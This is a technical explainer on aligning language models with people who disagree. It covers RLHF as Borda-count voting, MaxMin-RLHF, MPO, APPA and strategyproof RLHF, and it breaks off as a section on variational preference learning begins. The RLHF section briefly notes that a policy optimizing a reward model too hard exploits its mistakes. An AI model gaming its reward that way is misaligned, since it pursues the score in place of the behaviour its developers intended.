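# Aligning AI with people who disagree: multiple reward models, multiple policies and consensus ranking

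## The single reward model and the three alternatives to it

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. For the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, developers have mostly approached it through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict which response they prefer. It gives each response a single score, the same for everybody, and developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores.

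People disagree about politics, humour, how long a chatbot's explanations should be and when it should refuse a request. RLHF combines their preferences into a single score, using a rule for settling disagreements that nobody explicitly chose. Researchers have proposed three kinds of alternative: learning several reward models, offering several versions of the language model, and ranking outputs or principles by how widely people accept them.

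### How RLHF works

A *prompt* is the text a user enters, and a *policy* is the language model seen as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. RLHF adjusts the policy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the version of RLHF that later work usually follows. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3, which had only learned to continue text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. They hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps.

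First, the contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This gives a reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

Next came the comparisons. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so one prompt yielded between 6 and 36 of them. To turn comparisons into scores, RLHF relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that the chance of someone preferring response $y$ to response $y'$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

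$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the reward model and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible. That amounts to minimizing the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big),$$

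where $y^+$ is the response that the contractor preferred and $y^-$ the one that lost. Only differences matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing.

In the last step the policy practises on new prompts and reinforcement learning raises its expected reward, minus a penalty for straying from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

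The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. The penalty is there because the reward model is only an approximation, and a policy that optimizes it too hard ends up exploiting its mistakes. If the policy could take any form at all, the best one would be

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. A small $\beta$ makes small differences in reward count for a lot. (Some authors write the penalty as $1/\beta$, which reverses the meaning of the symbol.)

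The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. But Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had trained on the preferences of mostly English-speaking contractors in the United States and Southeast Asia, who followed OpenAI's instructions and agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They wrote that no training process could align a system with everyone's preferences at once, and suggested that one way forward was a model that can take on the preferences of different groups.

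### Fitting one reward is a vote

The Bradley–Terry formula makes sense if everyone has the same underlying scores and reads them with some error. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that RLHF assumes this, treating human choices as noisy reflections of one true reward. When people really differ, the same calculation still produces one set of scores, but it does so by combining their different preferences. Combining preferences is the subject of social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and collective decisions.

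The rule it follows has a name. Fix a prompt, and let $P(y \succ y')$ be the share of the population that prefers $y$ to $y'$. The *Borda score* of a response is the chance that a random person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative:

$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big].$$

The score goes back to the 18th-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed an equivalent way of counting votes. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof that the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses exactly by this score, under the idealized assumptions that comparison data is unlimited and the reward model can assign any reward to each response.

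The proof starts from the loss for one prompt, averaged over pairs of responses drawn independently from the same pool:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\mathbb{E}_{y,y'}\big[P(y \succ y')\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)\big].$$

At the minimum, nudging the score of any single response $y$ must leave the loss unchanged to first order. Differentiating with respect to $r(y)$ and setting the result to zero gives

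$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(y \succ z)\big] = \mathrm{Borda}(y).$$

So under the fitted scores, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual average win rate. The predicted rate for a response $y$ is $f(r(y))$, where $f(t)=\mathbb{E}_z[\sigma(t-r(z))]$. Since $\sigma$ is strictly increasing, so is $f$. Therefore, one response has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher reward.

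Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation behind this result to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments, and credit Anderson and colleagues (2009) with the theorem in nearly its present form. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) restated it for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but isn't given to the reward model, most obviously the identity of the person choosing. Real reward models are neural networks fitted to sparse data, so they follow the Borda ranking only approximately. They also have other flaws as voting rules, such as sensitivity to near-duplicate responses.

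The choice of rule can change which option wins. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, A, B and C. On the same ballots, the Borda count elects C, instant-runoff voting elects A, and ranked pairs elects B.

### Detailed, medium or short

A hypothetical case shows how the Borda rule can affect users. Suppose a question has three possible responses, which are detailed (D), medium (M) and short (S). 60% of users rank them D, M, S and 40% rank them S, M, D. Each user gets a value of 1 from their first choice, 0.7 from their second and 0 from their third.

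| Response | Worth to the 60% | Worth to the 40% | Average utility | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.27 |
| M | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |
| S | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.27 |

(The Borda scores leave out comparisons of a response with itself.)

D beats M, D beats S and M beats S, each by 60 to 40. The fitted rewards, centred on zero, are about 0.27, 0 and −0.27. They satisfy the equation from the proof, since the model predicts that D beats M 57% of the time and S 63% of the time, which averages to D's actual 60%. The individual predictions differ slightly from the actual votes because no three scores can give exactly 60% for all three pairs.

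D gets the highest reward, and training makes it more likely. If the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third, the optimal policy returns D 43% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 93% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. But M has the highest average utility. D gives 60% of users exactly what they want and the other 40% nothing they value, while M gives everyone a utility of 0.7. For any majority between 50% and 70%, D still gets the highest reward and M still has the better average.

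A different voting rule would be little help here. D is the first choice of an outright majority and wins both of its head-to-head votes, so it is also the Condorcet winner, the response that beats every other by majority. The comparisons don't record how much people care. If the second choice were worth 0.3 to everyone instead of 0.7, every vote and every fitted reward would stay the same, but M's average would drop to 0.3 and D would have the highest average. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that when hidden context affects the choices, no deterministic method that uses only comparisons is guaranteed to rank responses by average utility, even with unlimited data.

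The Borda score replaces a response's utility to a person with its place in that person's ranking. In the example, the utilities 1, 0.7 and 0 become the evenly spaced values 1, 0.5 and 0, and M loses the 0.2 that would have put it ahead.

In their own example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This helps the majority slightly but does much more harm to the students who needed the grant.

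I would not conclude from this that the Borda rule is simply a bad one.

A rule that gave full weight to intensity would give influence to whoever has the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues note could be dangerous. Halpern and colleagues add that Borda tends to favour broadly acceptable responses over polarizing ones. It fails to favour M only because everybody ranks M in the middle, and the middle of three places scores exactly a half.

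The rule also rewards misreporting. Suppose the 40% who like short responses report M, S, D, as if M were their favourite. Every reported ranking now puts M above S, M's Borda score rises to 0.7, and M beats D. This raises the minority's payoff from 0 to 0.7. The majority can respond by misreporting too, and if they report D, S, M, D wins again. Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count encourages this, and annotators who want to influence a model have the same incentive.

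### Disagreement and noise

A 60–40 split can come about in two ways. All annotators may lean slightly toward D, each picking it six times in ten, with slips and moods explaining the other choices. Or six annotators in ten may want D every time and the other four never. If the split is noise, averaging is the right treatment. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under a mild further condition, the fitted reward ranks responses by average utility when people's deviations from that average are independent and identically distributed across responses. The D/M/S case breaks this assumption because nobody deviates from the average on M, while the two groups deviate in opposite directions on D and S.

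The usual data cannot distinguish between the two explanations. According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per person gives the same data whether a population is indifferent or evenly split between strong opposing preferences, but two per person can be enough to tell these cases apart under mild conditions. In the example, suppose each user compares D with M and then M with S. In the divided population, 60% would choose D and then M, compared with only 36% if both splits came from independent slips. Yet most of the InstructGPT comparisons were labeled by a single contractor, to save money.

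Some of the evidence does suggest that disagreement between labelers is noise. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier RLHF project, found that labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time. Taking the most common of three labels raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, and when the researchers discussed comparisons with each other, they agreed about 95% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside the training group almost as well as those of contractors inside it (69.6% against 72.4%). But the researchers had screened these contractors partly for agreement with themselves, so the pool was unlikely to show much deep disagreement.

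Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied the disagreements themselves in *Diverging Preferences*. In two datasets where several people had judged each pair of responses, they found conflicting preferences in 39% of pairs (MultiPref) and 24% of pairs (HelpSteer2). They then sorted samples of the conflicts by cause. More than 75% involved things like verbosity, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. Verbosity, which also divides users over D, M and S, was a factor in 38% and 44% of the sampled conflicts in the two datasets. Errors in a response were a factor in 14% and 24%. These shares are rough, because the three authors who coded the same 50 examples from each dataset agreed only moderately. Still, carelessness probably doesn't explain most of the conflicts.

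In one study, Bradley–Terry reward models trained on every individual label still favoured one response about as strongly on contested pairs as on agreed ones. Many developers keep only the majority label for each pair, so their reward models are trained on a 60–40 split as if it were unanimous.

### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three goals for a model when people really disagree, and most later work uses its terms. A question from *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) can illustrate all three: should the city expand car-free streets?

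*Overton pluralism* means showing the whole range of reasonable answers. It is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An Overton-pluralistic response would set out the cases for expanding access broadly, expanding it with exemptions and keeping current access. Somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a poor choice produces false balance.

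*Steerable pluralism* means that the model faithfully follows a stated perspective. If it is told to put access for people with limited mobility first, it reasons from that priority. The difficulties are deciding which perspectives to allow and avoiding stereotypes when the perspective is that of a broad group.

*Distributional pluralism* means matching the shares of views in a population. If half the residents would expand access broadly, 30% would expand it with exemptions and 20% would keep current access, the model gives those answers in those proportions. This suits simulated surveys and similar research, but the model repeats common views often even when they are harmful, and someone must first choose which population to match.

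These goals can conflict, because matching the shares of a population's preferences represents the population but serves individual users poorly. In the D/M/S example, a model that matched the population's first choices would return D 60% of the time and S 40% of the time, for an average utility of 0.52, which is worse than always returning D. A steerable model that knew each user's preference would score 1.

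Wu and Bodhwani add that a claim of pluralism means little unless it specifies whose preferences count. They imagine two equally large groups, one choosing an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' views still matches the overall 50–50 split. They also treat personalization as a separate goal, since predicting one user's taste does not show that a model represents a population. Among the 29 works that met their strictest criteria, only four pursued Overton pluralism. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) pursues it with a single small model trained with RLHF, whereas an earlier system combined several models.

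### Three families of methods

The division of methods into families grew out of a few sentences in the introductions of two papers. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) objected that existing methods aligned models with a "consensus-based user". They argued that this favoured certain principles, represented marginalized groups unfairly, and left engineers to fix the trade-offs before training. They called for *multi-policy strategies*, which produce a range of policies so that the trade-off can be chosen after training. A year later, in *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) sorted earlier work into methods that learn several reward functions, methods that look for consensus, and multi-policy methods. They repeated the criticism about marginalized groups, citing Rame and colleagues. In both papers this criticism is part of the motivation and comes from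 earlier literature, so it needs to be checked against actual consensus systems.

Methods with *multiple reward models* avoid averaging the groups' preferences during reward training. In the example, one reward model would learn from the 60% and another from the 40%. A developer who wants a single policy must then combine the two with a *social welfare function*, a rule that turns individual utilities into one measure. Maximizing the average (the utilitarian choice) selects M. Maximizing the minimum (the egalitarian choice) also selects M, because it leaves the worse-off group with 0.7, while the other responses leave it with 0. This assumes that a point of reward means the same to both groups, which comparisons alone cannot establish. It also assumes that someone can tell the groups apart from demographic data or patterns in their choices.

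A multi-policy strategy avoids the compromise. One policy returns D, another returns S, and every user gets their first choice. With more policies in between, the aim is to cover the *Pareto front*, the set of policies that cannot improve on one reward without losing on another. But someone has to match users to policies, and some responses affect people other than the user who asked. Halpern and colleagues also warn that a model fitted to each user may narrow what that user reads and reinforce their existing views.

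*Consensus ranking* orders outputs or principles by how widely people or groups accept them. It would favour M, the only response that nobody ranks last, as long as it measures acceptance across both groups instead of just counting majority votes, which D wins. The approach makes most sense when there can be only one output, such as a joint statement or a public rule. Its weakness is that it can favour bland responses that many people accept but few want.

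The families overlap. Chakraborty and colleagues learn several reward models and then train one policy. Reward models for individual users can serve steerable pluralism, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies them that way. Halpern and colleagues observe that a developer with a set of reward models can use it to show several responses side by side, write a consensus statement, pick the policy that suits a particular user, or sample from the whole mixture.

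## A reward model for each group and a policy for the worst-off group (MaxMin-RLHF)

In MaxMin-RLHF, Chakraborty and colleagues sort annotators into groups by their choices, fit a reward model to each group, and train one policy to maximize the score of whichever group scores lowest. They motivate the method with a theorem about how badly a single reward model can serve a group.

### How far one reward can miss a group

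Suppose group $u$ supplies a share $\eta(u)$ of the comparisons, and $p_u$ gives the probabilities of its members' choices. Fitting a single reward model to everyone's data pulls its predictions toward the weighted average

$$p^* = \sum_u \eta(u)\,p_u.$$

The proof assumes that the predictions match this average exactly, but a single set of scores can't always do that, as the D/M/S example showed.

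Suppose a majority of 80% chooses the first of two responses 90% of the time, and a minority of 20% chooses it 10% of the time. The average rate is 74%, which is 16 points from the majority's rate and 64 points from the minority's. With two groups, a group's distance from the average is its distance from the other group multiplied by $1-\eta(u)$.

Lemma 1 in the paper turns this into a statement about reward models. It assumes that rewards are linear in some features of the prompt and response, whose length is at most $D$. If $\phi^*$ holds the parameters of the single reward model and $\phi_u$ those of the model that fits group $u$, then

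$$\|\phi^*-\phi_u\| \ \ge\ \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D}.$$

The number $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group is. With two groups, it is the distance between their choice probabilities (0.8 in the example). With more groups, it is how much further $u$ is from some reference group than the next-furthest group is.

Theorem 1 carries the bound over to the policy. The *alignment gap* of a group is the value of the RLHF objective, scored with the group's own reward, under the group's best policy, minus its value under the policy that the single reward produces. Chakraborty and colleagues state that

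$$\text{Gap}_u \ \ge\ \frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^2 L}\cdot\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{D^2},$$

where $\lambda$ and $L$ are constants that depend on the features and the policies. The bound grows when a group has unusual preferences and when it supplies a small share of the data.

The proof in the appendix does not establish this formula. It shows that the gap is at least $\frac{\lambda}{4\beta^2L}\|\phi^*-\phi_u\|^2$ and then inserts Lemma 1. Squaring the lemma gives $\epsilon^2(1-\eta(u))^2/16D^2$, but the paper has $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))/16D^2$. Since $\epsilon$ and $1-\eta(u)$ are at most 1, the printed bound is stronger than the proof supports. In the 80/20 example the difference is modest, with a numerator of 0.64 instead of 0.41, but for a group with $\epsilon=0.1$ and the same share it is 0.08 instead of 0.0064. The proof also drops a normalizing term in an earlier step, when it converts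 a difference between policies into a difference between rewards.

The qualitative point survives. Substituting the formula for the optimal policy into the RLHF objective gives the gap exactly:

$$\text{Gap}_u = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}\,\|\,\pi_u\big),$$

where $\pi_u$ is the group's own best policy. Any other policy leaves the group with a gap. But this is equally true of the policy that MaxMin-RLHF produces. If two groups have different best policies, no single policy can bring both gaps to zero, so what Chakraborty and colleagues call an impossibility result doesn't favour their method over others that train one policy. It leaves open how to divide the loss.

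### Sorting the annotators

Developers rarely know which group an annotator belongs to. Chakraborty and colleagues infer it with a version of expectation-maximization, a standard method for fitting a model when some of the relevant labels are missing. It needs a record of who made each comparison, a number of groups chosen in advance, and a starting reward model for each group. It then alternates between two steps:

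1. For each annotator, compute how probable their choices are under each reward model, by multiplying the Bradley–Terry probabilities of all their comparisons. Assign the annotator to the model with the highest product.
2. Refit each reward model on the comparisons of the annotators now assigned to it.

The loop stops when the assignments stop changing. It needs several comparisons from each person. If one reward model gives each of an annotator's choices a probability of 0.7 and another gives each 0.5, a single comparison favours the first model by a ratio of only 1.4, but ten comparisons favour it by a ratio of 29. Like other methods of this kind, the loop can end with a poor grouping if it starts from poor reward models.

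### Training for the lowest-scoring group

With a reward model $r_u$ for each group, the policy's objective becomes

$$\max_\pi\ \min_u\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

This is the egalitarian social welfare function with the usual KL penalty. In each round, the algorithm estimates every group's expected reward under the current policy, then makes one update to increase the reward of the group with the lowest estimate. It uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. The group with the lowest estimate can change from one round to the next.

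In the D/M/S example, if each group's reward model recovers its members' utilities, the method picks M. With $\beta=0.1$ and the same even reference policy as before, it returns M 79% of the time, whereas ordinary RLHF returned D 93% of the time. The policy doesn't depend on the groups' sizes, so it would be the same with a 95–5 split as with the 60–40 split. The method can also randomize. If M were worth only 0.3 to everyone, then without the KL penalty the best policy would choose D and S half the time each, giving each group an expected utility of 0.5.

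Ignoring group size has two advantages. The shares in a preference dataset often reflect whom a company happened to hire, and weighting groups by those shares makes their influence depend on those hiring choices. Maximizing the worst-off group's reward also prevents a large group from gaining a little when a small group would lose a lot, as in the college-admissions example.

### Two experiments

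Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which they trained to write film reviews. They used fixed rules as annotators. A sentiment classifier selected positive reviews for the 80% majority, and a length count selected short ones for the 20% minority. With a single reward model, GPT-2 learned to write positive reviews that were longer than the minority preferred. With MaxMin-RLHF, it learned to write reviews that were both positive and short.

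This case is easy because the majority was indifferent to length and the minority to sentiment, so one review could fully satisfy both groups. D/M/S is harder because what one group likes best is worth nothing to the other.

The second experiment used preferences that actually conflicted. It trained Tulu2-7B, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 simulated annotators who each followed one of six instructions. The instructions formed three opposed pairs: answers for an elementary school pupil or for a PhD student in the field, concise or very informative answers, and friendly or unfriendly answers. Each group had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. The clustering assigned every user to the right group after four rounds, although real annotators rarely differ so clearly.

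The researchers then tested how a single reward model performs as one group outnumbers the other. With equal numbers of pupil-level and PhD-level users, the model predicted the PhD-level group's choices with 0.704 accuracy. This fell to 0.488 when pupil-level users outnumbered PhD-level users 2:1, to 0.452 at 6:1 and to 0.42 at 10:1. That is worse than guessing, because the model had learned the opposite preference. Its accuracy for the majority rose only from 0.668 to 0.716.

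The paper's total accuracy, which weights the two groups equally, falls from 0.686 at 1:1 to 0.568 at 10:1. A developer who weighted accuracy by each group's share of the data could easily miss this drop, because the result at 10:1 would be 0.689, about the same as at 1:1.

Finally, GPT-4 compared the trained policies with the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts, judging once from each group's point of view. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the trained policy won. The second group in each pair is the minority at the 10:1 ratio.

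| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, 1:1 data | Single reward, 10:1 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil / PhD student | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| Concise / informative | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| Friendly / unfriendly | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

At 10:1, the single-reward policy was worse for every minority than the model it started from, while MaxMin-RLHF improved on that model for all six groups. If two judges wanted exactly opposite things and cared about nothing else, each win for one would be a loss for the other, and their win rates would add up to 100. The sums for the single-reward policies at 10:1 were between 99.9 and 101. The sums for MaxMin-RLHF were between 110 and 118, so its policies must also have improved on something both groups valued.

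The comparison with the 10:1 column probably overstates what the max-min objective contributes. The clustering started from an even mix of the two groups, and MaxMin-RLHF appears to have used reward models trained on that balanced data. If so, the fairer baseline is the single reward at 1:1, whose sums are about 108. MaxMin-RLHF still does better for all six groups, but by 8 points in one case and by 3 or less in the others. With 50 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points. The experiment is convincing evidence that unbalanced data hurts minorities under a single reward, but much weaker evidence that optimizing the minimum is better than balancing the data.

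### Small groups, extreme groups and the number of groups

MaxMin-RLHF also performs worse when the data is unbalanced. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. As the minority shrank, the policy served it worse, and the minority had to make up about 20% of the data for the policy to serve it nearly as well as the majority. Chakraborty and colleagues had used exactly 20%. This happens because each reward model learns only from its own group, so a small group gets an inaccurate one, and training then optimizes the policy for a poor estimate of what the group wants.

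Mukherjee and colleagues propose writing each group's reward parameters as $\phi_u = B\,w_u$, where the matrix $B$ describes a small number of shared traits and is learned from everyone's data, and $w_u$ records how much group $u$ cares about each trait. A small group then needs only enough data to estimate a few weights. Mukherjee and colleagues report win rates up to 20% higher than those of MaxMin-RLHF on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and dialogue. The advantage depends on the groups having traits in common.

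Even with better estimates, the objection remains that a tiny group can dictate the result. Suppose 99% of users have the D-lovers' utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the other 1% value only S. Without the KL penalty, the max-min policy returns D half the time and S half the time. Everyone gets an expected utility of 0.5, whereas always returning D would give 99% of users a utility of 1. A group can get this treatment just by being hard to please, without any special claim to it such as poverty or past discrimination.

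It therefore matters who counts as a group, and the algorithm leaves that decision to the developer, who sets the number of clusters by hand. In the experiments, two was the right number because the researchers had created two groups. If a population contains three groups and the developer asks for two, one reward model averages over people who disagree, which is the problem the method was meant to solve. If the developer asks for too many, some clusters will consist of a few odd or careless annotators but affect the minimum as much as any other cluster. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also finds that averaging disadvantages minority groups, and it leaves clustering that adapts to the data for future work.

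### A common scale and a cheaper method

The minimum also requires comparing one group's rewards with another's. Because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, subtracting 10 from all of a group's rewards can make it the worst-off group in every round. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, point out that if one reward model scores every response lower than the others do, the policy will largely follow that model and neglect the rest. They correct each group's reward before taking the minimum:

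$$\tilde r_u(x,y) = r_u(x,y) - \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r_u(x,y')/\beta}\big].$$

The second term depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't affect which policy is best for the group, but it does change what being worst off means. With the corrected reward, a group's objective is the negative of its alignment gap, so the policy now minimizes the largest gap. A group that scores low under every possible policy no longer controls the outcome. The spread of rewards still differs between groups. A group whose members choose very consistently will have more widely spread rewards, so it will tend to count for more.

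The correction also leads to a shortcut. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy under this objective is a weighted geometric mean of the groups' own best policies:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \prod_u \pi_u(y\mid x)^{w_u},$$

with weights $w_u$ that are non-negative and add up to 1. A developer can therefore train a policy for each group in the ordinary way and then search only for the weights, with no further reinforcement learning. The search moves weight toward the groups with the largest gaps. In D/M/S with $\beta=0.1$, one group's policy returns D 95% of the time and the other's returns S 95% of the time, and each returns M only 5% of the time. Their geometric mean returns M 79% of the time, because M is the only response to which neither policy gives a negligible probability.

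Wang and colleagues tested MPO on Qwen 2.5-7B with three goals in place of groups: helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared each trained model with the one it started from. With $\beta=0.5$, MPO's lowest win rate across the three goals was 53.1%, against 46.1% for MaxMin-RLHF. With $\beta=0.1$, the lowest win rates were 46.3% and 44.6%, so both methods made the model worse on at least one goal. Part of the difference between the methods may come from the reward models, because MaxMin-RLHF used three ready-made ones while MPO's policies learned directly from preference data. MPO avoids the last round of reinforcement learning, but the paper doesn't report how much computation this saves, and the blended model needs more memory because it relies on all the separate policies.

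### Between the minimum and the average

A developer who finds the minimum too extreme can choose a milder rule. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, build on a family of rules from Park and colleagues (2024), which combines the rewards of $N$ groups as

$$\mathrm{Agg}_\alpha(r_1,\dots,r_N) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i}\Big).$$

As $\alpha$ goes to minus infinity, this becomes the minimum, and at $\alpha=0$ it is defined as the average. For a response worth 1 to one group and 0 to another, the result is 0.5 at $\alpha=0$, 0.38 at $\alpha=-1$ and 0.07 at $\alpha=-10$. Lowering $\alpha$ gives more weight to the worst-off group, but somebody still has to choose its value.

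APPA replaces the fixed $\alpha$ with a separate weight for each group, which rises when the policy has been serving that group badly. If two groups have recent average rewards of 0.8 and 0.6, their weights are about 0.12 and 0.88. Every group keeps some influence, whereas each update in MaxMin-RLHF serves only one group. Training is federated, so each group keeps its data and sends only its scores to a central server. In tests on two sets of opinion-survey questions with three models of up to 3 billion parameters, the researchers report improvements of up to 28% for the worst-served group over plain averaging. In most tests, overall alignment was also higher than with the minimum group reward.

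An earlier study by the same team gives a more mixed picture. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, to predict how people in different countries answer Pew survey questions. In one test the model ranked the possible answers, and its reward depended on how many it put in the same position as each country did. The worst-served country scored 0.47 when training used the average of the countries' rewards, 0.45 with adaptive weights and 0.44 with the minimum. The adaptive method did have the best average score, 0.61. (The discussion in the paper gives 0.61 as the worst-served country's score, but the results table lists it as the average.)

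So optimizing for the minimum produced a slightly lower minimum than optimizing for the average. The differences are small, and this version took the minimum separately for each question, while MaxMin-RLHF takes it over expected rewards. Still, the result is a warning that training a model for a particular outcome may not produce that outcome.

Ramesh and colleagues (2024) also focus on the worst-off group, but their method, group-robust preference optimization, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without reward models. This removes one source of error, but a developer must still decide how much weight to give the worst-off group.

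### Gains from exaggeration

All these rules assume that labelers report their preferences honestly. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show with a small example that MaxMin-RLHF rewards labelers who don't. The example has two labelers, and each counts as a group. Response $a$ scores 0.5 on each of two qualities, and response $b$ scores 0.75 on the first and 0 on the second. Labeler 1 values only the first quality, and labeler 2 gives each quality a weight of 0.5.

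| | Labeler 1, honest | Labeler 1, exaggerating | Labeler 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response $a$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Response $b$ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

If both labelers are honest, the lowest reward is 0.5 for $a$ and 0.375 for $b$, so the policy returns $a$. But labeler 1 can pretend to dislike the second quality as much as they like the first. Then $a$ appears to give them no reward, the policy switches to $b$, and their real reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A policy that can randomize would return $b$ only 57% of the time, which still raises labeler 1's expected reward to 0.64. In a large group, one person's answers barely change the reward model, so the incentive to lie is strongest for members of small clusters and for people who can coordinate.

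Ordinary RLHF has a similar weakness. The Borda rule encourages people to misreport their rankings, and according to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), people can also manipulate RLHF by overstating how strongly they prefer a response. The fitted rewards depend on how often a person chooses one response over another, so someone who always picks their favourite has more influence than someone whose choices reflect mixed feelings.

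A method is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ labelers, any strategyproof method can, in the worst case, achieve as little as $1/k$ of the best possible average utility. They convert the training method into a voting rule and apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a deterministic strategyproof rule with at least three possible winners must always pick the favourite of one particular voter. That favourite may be worth 1 to that voter and nothing to anyone else, even when another response is worth almost 1 to everybody.

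To get around this, they assume that rewards are linear in known features and that the policy can adjust each feature independently. The method then estimates every labeler's weight for each feature, allows for uncertainty in the estimates, and trains on the median weight. Labelers gain little by exaggerating, because one who already wants shorter responses than the median labeler cannot move the median by claiming to want them shorter still. Errors in the estimates leave a small incentive to misreport, which shrinks as each labeler supplies more comparisons.

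Using the median can lower average utility when people are divided. Suppose 60% of labelers give length a weight of 0.1 and 40% give it a weight of −1. The median is 0.1, so the policy writes long responses, but the mean is −0.34, so short responses would give a higher average utility. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that their method approaches the best average utility as the number of labelers grows, but the proof relies on the median approaching the mean, which doesn't happen in a population split like this one. The median also wouldn't protect the 40% as MaxMin-RLHF is meant to, because the size of their loss doesn't affect it.

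Changing the aggregation rule is only one response to misreporting. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats collecting feedback as its own design problem, in which a developer also chooses whom to ask and what incentives to give them.

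## One reward model that infers each user's preferences (variational preference learning)

A separate reward model for each person would remove the need to sort annotators into groups, but nobody answers enough questions to train one. According to *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), this usually takes thousands of comparisons, and a new user might be willing to make ten. A company would also have to train and maintain a language model for each user.

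Variational preference learning gets around this as SharedRep-RLHF does for small groups. One model learns what people have in common from everybody's data, so it needs each user's few answers only to learn what is particular to that user.

### A hidden variable for each user

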